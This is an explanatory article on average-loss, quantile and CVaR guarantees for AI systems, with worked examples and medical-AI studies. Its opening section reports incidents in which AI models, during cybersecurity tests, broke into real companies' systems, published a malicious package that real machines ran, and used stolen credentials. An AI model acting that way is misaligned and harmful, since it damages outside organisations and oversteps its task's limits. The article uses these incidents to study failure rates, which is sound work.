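# What average-loss, quantile and CVaR guarantees imply about rare severe AI failures

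## What do the three guarantees promise?

A statistical guarantee, or certificate, for an AI system is a proved upper bound on some summary of how badly the system performs. A developer runs the system on held-out examples, scores each output for harm or error, and computes the bound from the scores. The proof requires assumptions about how those examples relate to the cases the system will handle later, but none about the model's internals, so the same method works for a small classifier and for a neural network too large to analyse line by line.

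Early work in this field mostly bounded the average loss. Two other measures come from finance. Value-at-risk (VaR) is a quantile, a level that losses stay at or below in all but a small share of cases. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over that small share. A system that rarely fails severely can score well on any of the three, but how often it can fail depends heavily on which one the developer has bounded.

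### A rare severe failure, counted

In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reviewed the records of its cybersecurity tests. A typical test asks the model to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the 141,006 runs, making up three incidents, ended with a model inside the real systems of an outside organisation.

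Four of the six runs were of one test, in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the fictional target's name and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so it was online, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped once it concluded in its written reasoning that the target was real.

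Six in 141,006 is about one run in 23,500, but the rate depends on which cases are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth incident from transcripts that the first search had missed, for a total of seven runs. A wider automated scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar or worse severity. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but that scan included training environments, subagent logs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Every guarantee below concerns some such population of cases, and its figure means little until the developer specifies that population.

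### Losses and their distribution

A loss, $L$, is a number that measures how bad one output is. From here on, 0 means harmless, 1 means the worst outcome on the scale, and a severe failure is an output with a loss of 1. Published loss functions often measure milder errors than this suggests. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) uses the fraction of a tumour's pixels that an image model misses, and the distance between a model's answer and the correct one in a tree of categories.

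Inputs vary, so the loss varies too. The loss distribution records which losses occur and in what share of cases. A convenient way to write it down is the cumulative distribution function

$$F(x) = P(L \le x),$$

the share of cases whose loss is at most $x$.

One example will serve throughout. An AI assistant answers 10,000 requests, with these results:

| Loss | Requests | Share of requests | $F$ at this loss | Summed loss |
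|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | 90% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 900 | 9% | 0.99 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 0.8% | 0.998 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.2% | 1 | 20 |

For now, we assume that these shares are the assistant's true distribution, the one a developer with unlimited data would see. Twenty severe failures in 10,000 is one in 500, far more frequent than Anthropic's incidents. We use round figures so that readers can check every calculation by hand.

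### Mean, VaR and CVaR

The expected loss is the plain average over the distribution. The summed losses come to 105, and

$$E[L] = \frac{105}{10{,}000} = 0.0105.$$

VaR at level $\beta$ is the smallest value that the loss does not exceed with probability at least $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\beta = F^{-1}(\beta) = \inf\{x : F(x) \ge \beta\}.$$

The function $F^{-1}$ is the quantile function. When the requests are sorted from least to most harmful, $F^{-1}(\beta)$ is the loss of the request a fraction $\beta$ of the way along. At $\beta = 0.99$ this is request number 9,900, the last with a loss of 0.05, so $\mathrm{VaR}_{0.99} = 0.05$. The next request has a loss of 0.5.

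CVaR at level $\beta$ is the average loss over the worst $1-\beta$ share of cases, and that share is the tail mass. With $\beta = 0.99$ the tail holds 100 requests, 80 with a loss of 0.5 and 20 with a loss of 1:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.99} = \frac{80 \times 0.5 + 20 \times 1}{100} = 0.60.$$

*Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) defines VaR and CVaR for investment portfolios and gives 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the usual levels. It defines CVaR as the expected loss given that the loss is at or above VaR. For simplicity, it assumes that the loss distribution has no jumps, meaning that no single loss value accounts for a positive share of cases. Scores for AI outputs routinely violate this assumption. In the example, 90% of requests have a loss of 0 and another 9% have a loss of 0.05. Applying the portfolio definition literally at $\beta = 0.99$ means averaging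 every loss of 0.05 or more. That average covers 1,000 requests instead of the worst 100, which lowers CVaR from 0.60 to 0.105.

The repair is to count only as many of the tied cases as the tail has room for. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, give a definition that does this for any distribution ("expected shortfall" is another name for CVaR). For losses, with $q$ standing for $\mathrm{VaR}_\beta$, it reads

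$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta = \frac{1}{1-\beta}\Big( E\big[L\,\mathbf{1}\{L > q\}\big] + q\,\big(F(q) - \beta\big) \Big).$$

The first term accounts for the losses above $q$. The second accounts for the rest of the tail, which consists of cases exactly at $q$. At $\beta = 0.995$ the tail contains 50 requests, made up of the 20 with a loss of 1 and 30 of the 80 with a loss of 0.5. The formula gives $(0.002 + 0.5 \times 0.003)/0.005 = 0.70$, which is the average loss of those 50 requests.

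Acerbi and Tasche also prove that CVaR defined this way changes continuously with the level, whereas VaR can jump. Moving $\beta$ from 0.99 to 0.9901 shifts the cut by a single request, but it raises VaR from 0.05 to 0.5 and CVaR only from 0.600 to 0.601. VaR can therefore depend heavily on the exact level chosen, at least when scores take only a few widely spaced values.

### Three ways of weighting the same line of cases

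All three measures are weighted averages of the quantile function. Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, build their method on this fact. Take a weighting function $\psi(p) \ge 0$ on the interval from 0 to 1 whose total weight is 1, and define

$$R_\psi = \int_0^1 \psi(p)\,F^{-1}(p)\,dp.$$

Here $p$ is a position in the line of cases, running from the most harmless at 0 to the worst at 1, and $\psi$ fixes how much each position counts. Equal weight everywhere gives the expected loss. To see why, draw $p$ at random and read off $F^{-1}(p)$: in the example 90% of draws land on 0, 9% on 0.05, 0.8% on 0.5 and 0.2% on 1, exactly the distribution of $L$. Putting all the weight on the single position $\beta$ gives VaR. Spreading it evenly over the positions from $\beta$ to 1 gives

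$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta = \frac{1}{1-\beta}\int_\beta^1 F^{-1}(p)\,dp,$$

which agrees with the tie-splitting formula above.

| Measure | Weight $\psi(p)$ | Value in the example | Weight on the 20 severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1 at every position | 0.0105 | 0.002 |
| VaR at 0.99 | all at $p = 0.99$ | 0.05 | 0 |
| CVaR at 0.99 | 100 from $p = 0.99$ up, 0 below | 0.60 | 0.2 |

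The last column shows why this view is useful. The severe failures occupy the final 0.2% of the line and carry 0.2% of the weight in the mean, 20% in CVaR and none in VaR at 0.99. Replacing all 20 of them with losses of 0.5 would not change that VaR.

CVaR at level $\beta$ is never below VaR at the same level, and never below the expected loss. This is because the quantile function never decreases, so its average over levels from $\beta$ to 1 is at least its value at $\beta$ and at least its average over all levels. When $\beta = 0$, CVaR equals the expected loss.

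The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's first count. If the six runs score 1 and the other 141,000 are assumed to score 0, the mean is about 0.00004 and VaR at 0.99 is 0. CVaR at 0.99 averages the six over a tail of about 1,410 runs, which gives about 0.004. CVaR reaches 1 only at a level near 0.99996, where the tail contains just the six runs. Failures this rare therefore have little or no effect on the mean, or on VaR and CVaR at the levels customary in finance.

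Notation differs between papers in this literature. Here the level $\beta$ is the large number, such as 0.99, and the tail mass $1-\beta$ is the small one, as in Rockafellar and Uryasev and in Snell and colleagues. Acerbi and Tasche write $\alpha$ for the tail mass, and they work with profits, so their bad outcomes are at the low end. Their expected shortfall at level 0.01 is CVaR at 0.99. Rockafellar and Uryasev use $\alpha$ for the VaR value itself, while Angelopoulos and colleagues use it for the ceiling that the user sets for the expected loss, which is what it means from here on. A reader who mistakes a level of 0.99 for a tail mass of 0.99 averages the worst 9,900 requests in the example and gets 0.0106 instead of 0.60. They may well miss the error, because 0.0106 looks like a good result.

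### From a measure to a guarantee

No developer knows $F$. A developer has a calibration set: held-out examples with scores $L_1, \dots, L_n$. These scores bear on the next case, $L_{n+1}$, only if the calibration examples resemble it in some definite sense, and the usual sense is exchangeability. The losses are exchangeable if

$$(L_1, \dots, L_{n+1}) \overset{d}{=} (L_{\pi(1)}, \dots, L_{\pi(n+1)})$$

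for every permutation $\pi$, where $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same joint distribution as". *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) puts the idea in plain words: the index of each variable is immaterial. Shuffle the list, and nobody could tell from the losses that the order had changed.

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability doesn't require independence. Suppose an operator tosses a coin to decide which of two model versions will answer all of next week's requests. A bad first answer is evidence that the worse version was chosen, and so that more bad answers will follow. The losses are therefore dependent, but they are still exchangeable because their order carries no information. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) explains that averaging several distributions under which the examples are independent preserves exchangeability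 but usually destroys independence. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), any mixture of exchangeable distributions is also exchangeable.

Losses can all have the same distribution without being exchangeable. Suppose the second request repeats the first and gets the same answer, while the third is drawn independently from the same distribution. Each of the three losses then has the same distribution, but the first two always agree, while the first and third may not. Swapping the second and third losses therefore changes the joint distribution.

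Among $n+1$ exchangeable losses, each is equally likely to be strictly the largest, and at most one can be. The probability that the next loss exceeds every calibration loss is therefore at most $1/(n+1)$. With 999 calibration losses, it is at most one in a thousand for any model and any distribution. This argument does not limit how far the next loss might exceed the others. In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to a batch of new cases. They assume independent draws and, in the simplest version, no ties. The ordered calibration losses then divide the scale into $n+1$ bins, and every possible set of bin counts for the new losses is equally likely.

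The exchangeability assumption can fail in the very situations that produce severe failures. Anthropic reports that its pre-release testing had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was simulated or real and had no intended solution within its scope. A calibration set that lacks such situations by design is not exchangeable with a stream of cases that includes them, however large the set is.

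Guarantees built on calibration data come in more than one form. Conformal risk control (CRC), the procedure of Angelopoulos and colleagues, uses the data to set a threshold in the system so that the expected loss on the next case is at most $\alpha$. That expectation averages over the draw of the calibration set as well as over the next case. A high-probability guarantee instead holds for at least a $1-\delta$ share of the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. Snell and colleagues illustrate the second form with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for averages of independent values between 0 and 1. It certifies

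$$E[L] \le \bar{L} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\bar{L}$ is the average calibration loss. If 10,000 calibration losses happened to average exactly 0.0105, the certified bound at $\delta = 0.05$ would be $0.0105 + 0.0122 = 0.0227$, more than twice the true mean. Sharper inequalities narrow the gap, but some margin for the luck of the draw remains.

Snell and colleagues' method can bound all three measures from one calibration set. It computes a function that, with high probability, lies at or below $F$ everywhere. A lower cumulative distribution function has a higher quantile at every position, and the weights $\psi$ are never negative, so each measure computed from the lower function is an upper bound on the true one.

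A user who receives all of these bounds knows a fair amount about the shape of the losses, but a certificate often gives only one. Let $\alpha$, $v$ and $c$ be certified bounds on the expected loss, VaR and CVaR. We ignore the sampling margin, so each bound equals the true value in the example. Suppose one user learns only that $\alpha = 0.0105$, another only that $v = 0.05$ at level 0.99, and a third only that $c = 0.60$ at the same level. None of them sees the table. The assistant in the table produced 20 losses of 1, but assistants with very different tables would satisfy the same certificates. Given only one of these numbers, how many of the 10,000 requests could have ended in a loss of 1?

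## How many severe failures can a low average loss hide?

A user who knows only that the average loss over the 10,000 requests is at most 0.0105 can conclude that at most 105 of them had a loss of 1, but can't prove a tighter bound.

### Markov's inequality

The ceiling comes from Markov's inequality, which holds for any loss that is never negative. For every severity level $x > 0$,

$$P(L \ge x) \le \frac{E[L]}{x} \le \frac{\alpha}{x}.$$

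To prove it, compare $L$ with a cruder score that equals $x$ when the loss reaches $x$ and 0 otherwise. The cruder score never exceeds $L$, so its average cannot exceed the average of $L$:

$$x\,P(L \ge x) = E\big[x\,\mathbf{1}\{L \ge x\}\big] \le E[L].$$

Dividing by $x$ gives the first inequality, and the certificate $E[L] \le \alpha$ gives the second.

The bound is tight. Suppose a system's loss is exactly $x$ in a share $\alpha/x$ of cases and 0 in the rest. Its average loss is $\alpha$, so it meets the bound exactly. A better bound requires information besides the average.

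| Severity level $x$ | Most requests that can reach it, given a mean of 0.0105 | Requests that do reach it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,100 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 210 | 100 |
| 1 | 105 | 20 |

The ceilings in the middle column cannot all be reached at once. A mean loss of 0.0105 over 10,000 requests is a total loss of 105. That total could come from 105 severe failures with a loss of 1 each, or from 210 losses of 0.5 and no severe failures. The same certified mean is therefore compatible with any number of severe failures from 0 to 105.

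The total loss that a bound on the mean permits grows with traffic. At a million requests a day, a certified mean of 0.01 permits 10,000 daily losses of 1, or 200,000 of 0.05, which most operators would find much easier to tolerate.

### Trading mild errors for severe ones

On this scale one severe failure costs as much as 20 mild errors of 0.05, so a change to the system can swap one for the other without moving the average. Suppose an update removes all 900 mild errors and adds 45 severe failures:

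| Loss | Requests before | Requests after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | 9,855 |
| 0.05 | 900 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 20 | 65 |
| Summed loss | 105 | 105 |

The mean loss stays at 0.0105. Severe failures more than triple, while the share of requests with no error rises from 90% to 98.55%. A team that tracked only accuracy and average loss would probably ship this update.

Updating a real model can change which questions it gets wrong while barely changing its average accuracy. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-4B, learned a set of medical exam questions. On four other tasks, 3.56% of its answers then went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right, so its accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points. These figures don't include severity, so they don't show whether the new errors were worse than the old ones.

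Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, scored the severity of errors that 34 models made on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist marked which wrong options could plausibly lead to meaningful harm if a clinician acted on them. Wrong answers fell from 24.0% when models received a single retrieved context per question to 21.9% when they received a report from a multi-step search, but high-risk errors rose from 9.6% to 10.3%. That rise is only one or two questions out of 200, and a stricter category of unsafe answers fell slightly, from 1.9% to 1.6%. The safest reading is that high-risk errors did not fall along with the overall error rate.

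Models with equal error rates can also differ in how bad their errors are. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, scored the answers of 21 open-weight models to 10,000 factual questions on a severity scale from 0 to 4. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 0.586. In the fitted upper tails, the number of errors at or above a given severity fell by a factor of about 4.5 per extra point for DeepSeek and about 13 for Ministral. The fitted slopes are sensitive to how severity is divided into levels. When Wang merged the nine levels into five, the new ranking of models correlated at only 0.16 with the original.

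### How conformal risk control produces the bound

A developer whose system has an adjustable level of caution can use CRC to get a mean guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues demonstrate this on images of the gut, in which the model PraNet looks for polyps, growths that can become cancerous. The procedure has four steps.

1. Turn the model into a family of systems with one dial, $\lambda$. PraNet gives every pixel a probability of belonging to a polyp, and the system marks each pixel whose probability is at least $1-\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ marks more pixels, and $\lambda = 1$ marks the whole image.
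2. Define the loss $L_i(\lambda)$ as the fraction of the true polyp pixels in image $i$ that the system leaves unmarked. Turning the dial up can lower this loss but never raise it.
3. Compute the average loss $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ over $n$ calibration images at each setting of the dial.
4. Deploy the smallest setting that passes a slightly strengthened test:

$$\hat\lambda = \inf\Big\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha\Big\}.$$

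Here $B$ is the largest possible loss, which is 1 when the loss is a fraction of pixels. If no setting passes, the developer deploys the most cautious one. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, a setting passes only if its average calibration loss is at most 0.0991, instead of 0.1.

The proof depends on the correction term $B/(n+1)$. Suppose the developer also knew the loss curve of the next image, $L_{n+1}$, and let $\lambda'$ be the smallest setting at which the average loss over all $n+1$ images is at most $\alpha$. The correction term assigns the next image the worst possible loss, so any setting that passes the real test also keeps this average at or below $\alpha$. Hence $\hat\lambda \ge \lambda'$, and because more caution never raises the loss, $L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda) \le L_{n+1}(\lambda')$.

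The setting $\lambda'$ depends on the collection of $n+1$ loss curves but not on their order. Under exchangeability, the next image is equally likely to be any member of that collection, so its expected loss at $\lambda'$ is the collection's plain average. Together,

$$E[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)] \le E[L_{n+1}(\lambda')] = E\Big[\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} L_i(\lambda')\Big] \le \alpha.$$

(The full theorem also assumes that the loss curves are right-continuous, so that the smallest passing setting exists, and that the most cautious setting has a loss of at most $\alpha$.)

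Angelopoulos and colleagues repeated the polyp experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data, calibrating on 1,000 images and testing on the other 781. The average loss was 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114 across splits, so a system calibrated on a particular set can have an average loss above 0.1.

The result lies so close to the target because CRC picks the least cautious setting that passes. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, if the draws are independent and the loss curves don't jump at predictable places, the expected loss is at least $\alpha - 2B/(n+1)$, which is 0.098 here. A developer who sets $\alpha = 0.1$ as a ceiling should therefore expect an average loss of about 0.1. By Markov's inequality, a system with that average could miss the entire polyp in up to one image in ten, or at least half of it in up to one in five.

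The proof also fails if more caution can raise the loss. Suppose an assistant refuses more requests as $\lambda$ grows. Harmful answers become rarer, but the loss may rise if it also counts refusals of urgent medical questions. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for losses of this kind, the expected loss under CRC can come arbitrarily close to $B$ for any $\alpha$.

In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) replaces the requirement with stability, meaning that adding or removing one example hardly changes the loss at the chosen setting. A loss that never rises with caution is stable enough to keep the bound on average loss at $\alpha$. For other bounded losses, he assumes independent draws, a finite grid of settings and one setting that is always safe, and proves a bound of $\alpha$ plus a margin that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000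 calibration examples and 101 settings, his formula gives a margin of about 0.025, more than twice the average loss in the running example.

### Where the loss collects

An average over inputs can also hide failures concentrated on a few hard inputs. In the study by Wind and colleagues, models answering without retrieved text made high-risk errors 12.0% of the time. On the 15 worst questions, the rates ranged from 52.9% to 97.1%. Those questions make up 7.5% of the benchmark but must account for at least a third of the high-risk errors.

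CRC uses the same dial setting for every input, so it leaves such differences in place. In *ReCIRC*, Marcondes e Resende, Graziadei and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on polyp images, again with PraNet and a target of 0.10. They sorted the images into five bins by PraNet's uncertainty, measured by how close its pixel probabilities were to 0.5. Each of 20 repetitions used 700 images for calibration, 398 for testing and another 700 to train their own method.

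| Polyp images, target 0.10 | Ordinary CRC | ReCIRC |
|---|---|---|
| Average fraction of polyp pixels missed | 0.0917 | 0.0956 |
| Same, in the worst of the five bins | 0.3941 | 0.1092 |
| Average marked area, in pixels | 15,538 | 22,455 |

Ordinary CRC met its target with an average loss below 0.10, yet in the worst bin the system missed nearly 40% of the polyp area in an average image. The miss rate rose steeply towards the hardest images. Marcondes e Resende and colleagues also report the average excess over the target across the five bins, counting a bin below the target as zero. For ordinary CRC this was 0.0588, one fifth of the worst bin's excess of 0.2941, so essentially all of the excess came from one bin in each repetition. If the bins held equal numbers of images, that bin would contribute about 86% of the total loss, and the other four would have an average loss under 0.02.

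ReCIRC gives each image its own threshold. It trains a regression model to predict how an image's expected loss falls as $\lambda$ rises, using 90 summary values of PraNet's probabilities for that image. It then picks the $\lambda$ at which the predicted loss equals a chosen risk budget $a$, so hard images get a higher $\lambda$ than easy ones under the same budget. Ordinary CRC calibrates the single number $a$ on separate data.

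Because the last step is ordinary CRC, the average loss stays at or below $\alpha$ in expectation even if the predicted curves are poor, but hard images have no such guarantee. If the predicted curve understates an image's true risk by up to 0.2, the expected loss on that image can exceed its budget by 0.2. Marcondes e Resende and colleagues state that the finite-sample guarantee still applies only to the average over all inputs. Proving a limit for each sufficiently large group requires a different kind of bound.

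In the polyp experiment, the improvement came with marked areas about 45% larger, which leaves a doctor more healthy tissue to check. The improvement was also uneven across tasks. In a letter-recognition test, ReCIRC lowered the worst group's miss rate from 0.2861 to 0.1848, still well above the target of 0.10, while the average number of letters in its answers fell from 3.1 to 2.2.

Groups can have similar average losses and still contain severe failures. The mean loss in the worst bin is 0.1092, so by Markov's inequality the system could miss the whole polyp in almost 11% of that bin's images.

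### A guarantee for medical summaries

The same problem is harder to see in language models, because the loss function often counts sentences regardless of what they contain. In medical summaries, for example, much of the danger lies in what the model leaves out. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical consultations, found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Most of these errors were omissions of an appropriate action. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who assessed AI summaries of patient charts reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information.

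Bedi, Lin and colleagues (*CARE*, 2026) built a layer that checks such summaries and points a clinician to likely errors. The layer has two separate guarantees, both with a target of 0.15 in the main experiments.

The first covers hallucinations, here meaning summary sentences that the source does not support. A document's loss is 1 if at least one hallucinated sentence goes unflagged, and 0 otherwise. CRC bounds the expected loss, which is the share of documents with an unflagged hallucination. One chart summary in the physicians' study described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record said "moderate". Under this loss, failing to flag an error like that counts the same as failing to flag a trivial invented detail.

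The second guarantee covers omissions. CARE shows the clinician source sentences that seem both important and absent from the summary, and a document's loss is the fraction of its true omissions that CARE does not show. CARE uses two thresholds, one for importance and one for absence, so the single-threshold version of CRC does not apply. Bedi and colleagues instead use Learn then Test, which treats each pair of thresholds as a hypothesis to test on the calibration data. This guarantees with 95% probability that the average loss is at most 0.15.

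Suppose a patient's record has 20 true omissions, and one of them is a dangerous drug allergy. If CARE shows the clinician the other 19, the document's loss is 0.05, well below the target. The loss would be the same if the missing sentence were trivial. In any document with at least seven true omissions, missing only one gives a loss of at most $1/7 \approx 0.143$. CARE could therefore miss the most dangerous omission in every document in a collection of such documents and still meet the guarantee.

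A low average loss can hide even more missed omissions when records are long. In a set of hospital discharge records averaging 358.5 source sentences, about 61% of the sentences counted as omissions, or roughly 220 per record. At that length, a loss of 0.15 means about 33 missed sentences. CARE's average loss was lower, at 0.091, but it still missed at least one omission in 93.6% of these records. Across the three datasets with long documents, that share ranged from 56% to 94%.

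Short documents show the opposite pattern. On chest X-ray reports, the average loss was only 0.020 and the 95th percentile was 0, but the 99th percentile was 1.0. At least about 1% of the reports therefore had a loss of 1, meaning that CARE showed none of their true omissions. By Markov's inequality, an average loss of 0.020 allows at most 2% of reports to have a loss of 1, so the actual share is within about a factor of two of the maximum. It is this high because a report with a single omission can only have a loss of 0 or 1.

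Bedi and colleagues say that their method could weight omissions by severity, but that they did not do this because their datasets lack clinically validated weights. A bound on average loss also depends on who labels the data. Their labels came mostly from GPT-5, and clinicians did not always agree with it. On 15 documents from a set of doctor–patient conversations, the omission loss was 3.3% by GPT-5's labels, 6.7% by one clinician's and 21.0% by another's.

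### What a small enough average does limit

For harms that add up, the average is the right thing to bound. Over $N$ requests, the expected total loss is at most $N\alpha$, even if the losses depend on one another, because expectations add. If losses represent compensation payments, an operator can use a certified mean of 0.01 to work out how much money to set aside for a million requests. The operator may hardly care whether the total consists of many small payments or a few large ones.

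A small $\alpha$ also limits severe failures directly. With $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, a system that handles a million requests a day can have at most one loss of 1 per day in expectation, even if it makes no milder errors.

Such a certificate is hard to obtain. Even if every calibration loss is 0, the CRC test requires $B/(n+1) \le \alpha$, so the developer needs at least $B/\alpha - 1$ calibration examples. For $\alpha = 10^{-6}$ and $B = 1$, that is 999,999 examples, and at this minimum size a single mild error makes the test fail. The procedure then falls back to the most cautious setting, which for an assistant may mean refusing every request.

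Mild errors also limit how low a certificate can go. In the running example, the 900 losses of 0.05 alone contribute 0.0045 to the mean, so no valid certificate can go below that while they remain, even if the assistant never failed severely. A separate loss that counts only catastrophes removes this limit, but CRC would still need the 999,999 examples.

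## What can happen beyond a guaranteed quantile?

A quantile bound limits how often the loss exceeds a threshold, but not by how much. In the running example, all 100 of the worst requests could be severe failures without changing VaR at 0.99.

### Frequency without severity

For any level $\beta$ and any value $v$,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\beta \le v \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P(L > v) \le 1-\beta.$$

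To prove this, we use the definition of VaR as the smallest $x$ for which $F(x) \ge \beta$. If losses above $v$ have probability at most $1-\beta$, then $F(v) \ge \beta$, so VaR is at most $v$. Conversely, $F$ never decreases, so $\mathrm{VaR}_\beta \le v$ implies $F(v) \ge F(\mathrm{VaR}_\beta) \ge \beta$. A certified quantile therefore limits the total probability of losses above $v$ and nothing else about them.

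The certificate $v = 0.05$ at level 0.99 allows up to 100 of the 10,000 requests to have a loss above 0.05. An assistant with 100 losses of 1 would satisfy the same certificate, even though it would have five times as many severe failures as the actual assistant.

The ceiling of 100 depends on the level $\beta$ and not on $v$, as long as $v$ is below 1. Lowering $v$ from 0.9 to 0 improves the other 99% of requests but proves nothing new about severe failures. Lowering the ceiling requires a higher $\beta$, which takes more data. A ceiling of one in a million takes 999,999 calibration examples without a severe failure. CRC needs as many for a mean that low, but a single mild error would make its test fail, while here it only raises $v$ to 0.05.

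If no loss can exceed a cap $B$, a bound on the quantile also gives a weak bound on the mean. Every loss is at most $v$, plus at most $B - v$ more in the cases that exceed $v$:

$$E[L] \le v + (B-v)\,P(L>v) \le \beta v + (1-\beta)B.$$

With $v = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.99$ and $B = 1$, the bound on the mean is 0.0595, almost six times the true mean of 0.0105. A system reaches this bound if, out of 10,000 requests, 9,900 have a loss of 0.05 and the other 100 have a loss of 1. Without a cap on the loss, a guaranteed quantile doesn't bound the mean. If one request in 1,000 has a loss of $M$ and the rest have none, the mean is $M/1{,}000$, but VaR at 0.99 is 0 however large $M$ is.

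In the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, Simeone (2026) also distinguishes how often a system fails from how badly it fails. He suggests looking at the gap between VaR and CVaR, which measures how far the loss exceeds the certified level, on average, when the certificate fails. In the running example the gap is $0.60 - 0.05 = 0.55$. If the worst 100 requests all had a loss of 1, it would be 0.95.

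### Prediction sets carry the same limit

A developer may rely on a quantile guarantee without calling it one. Suppose a diagnostic model lists the conditions a patient might have, and the list contains the true condition at least 99% of the time. A doctor compares the worst result each treatment could have for any condition on the list, and picks the treatment whose worst result is mildest. If that result is a loss of 0.05, the loss can exceed 0.05 only when the true condition is missing from the list. This happens at most 1% of the time, so VaR at 0.99 is at most 0.05.

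Simeone proves this for any set of possible outcomes that contains the truth with a guaranteed probability. The proof does not limit the loss when the truth lies outside the set. If the model lists migraine and sinusitis but the patient has meningitis, a treatment that is safe for both listed conditions may still lead to the patient's death.

Conformal prediction, a common way to build such sets from calibration data, guarantees the 99% only on average over patients, just as CRC bounds only an average over inputs. So the lists could be wrong more often for patients with unusual symptoms.

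### Two systems in the wrong order

Two hypothetical systems each answer 10,000 requests. System P has a loss of 1 on 0.9% of them and 0 on the rest, while system Q has a loss of 0.1 on 2% of them and 0 on the rest.

| | System P | System Q | Lower (better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with any error | 90 | 200 | P |
| Severe failures | 90 | 0 | Q |
| VaR at 0.99 | 0 | 0.1 | P |
| Expected loss | 0.009 | 0.002 | Q |
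| CVaR at 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Q |

P has the lower VaR at 0.99 because 99.1% of its losses are 0, so its 99% quantile is 0. Only 98% of Q's losses are 0, so its 99% quantile is the loss from a mild error. But P has the higher CVaR at 0.99 because its worst 100 requests include 90 severe failures, while Q's worst 100 are all mild errors.

Which system has the lower VaR depends on the level. At 0.98 or below, both have a VaR of 0. Between 0.98 and 0.991, P has the lower VaR. Above 0.991, Q does, because P's VaR jumps to 1 while Q's stays at 0.1. A developer who can choose the level after seeing the losses could therefore make either system look better. Q has the lower mean loss, and the lower CVaR at every level.

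P is the better choice when any error spoils the result, as when a single wrong character invalidates a cryptographic key, because P makes 90 errors and Q makes 200. In that case, Q's errors should also have a loss of 1, and P would then rank first or tie on all three measures.

### What happens when people optimise a quantile

A low quantile is weaker evidence of safety if somebody chose the system for its low quantile. Suppose a team wants to reduce the assistant's VaR at 0.99 from 0.05 to 0, which requires at least 9,900 of the 10,000 requests to have no error. An update fixes all 900 mild errors but turns the 80 losses of 0.5 into losses of 1. VaR falls to 0, and the mean loss falls slightly, from 0.0105 to 0.0100. However, severe failures rise from 20 to 100, and CVaR rises from 0.60 to 1.

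A team can make a model's worst failures more severe without intending to. If it trains fifty variants and ships the one with the lowest 99% VaR, the selection doesn't penalize a variant for doing even worse on its worst 1% of answers. Any training change that improves ordinary answers but makes those failures more severe will look like progress.

Basak and Shapiro studied this incentive in investors in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001). Their investor maximises the expected utility of wealth at a fixed date under a VaR limit, which caps the probability of ending below a set floor. In their numerical examples, the floor is 90% of starting wealth and the cap is 1%, 2.5% or 5%. In their idealised market, the investor can buy protection against any particular state of the economy, and protection costs most for the worst states.

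The best strategy divides the possible states into three ranges:

- In good states, the investor's wealth stays above the floor without extra protection.
- In intermediate states, the investor buys just enough protection to finish exactly at the floor.
- In the worst states, the investor buys no protection. Their total probability is exactly the level that the rule permits.

Only the probability of the unprotected states matters for the limit, so the cheapest way to comply is to leave the states that cost most to protect unprotected. Protecting the intermediate states also uses up money. As a result, the investor ends up poorer in the worst states than an investor with no limit.

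This last effect is modest. In Basak and Shapiro's examples, losses in the worst states are 1% to 10% higher with the VaR limit than without it. The difference is much larger between the VaR limit and a limit on expected losses below the floor, which accounts for the size of a loss. For an investor with logarithmic utility, a three-month horizon and a permitted probability of 5%, losses in the worst states are almost twice as high under the VaR limit as under an expected-loss limit of 1% of starting wealth. In many other examples they are two to ten times as high. For more cautious investors with a short horizon, the two limits lead to nearly equal losses.

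The VaR limit can also encourage gambling. When the market has fallen and the investor is close to missing the floor, the investor does best by holding more stocks than an unrestricted investor would, in the hope of getting back above the floor. If the market keeps falling, the larger holding makes the loss worse. Under the expected-loss limit, the investor never holds a larger share of stocks than an unrestricted investor.

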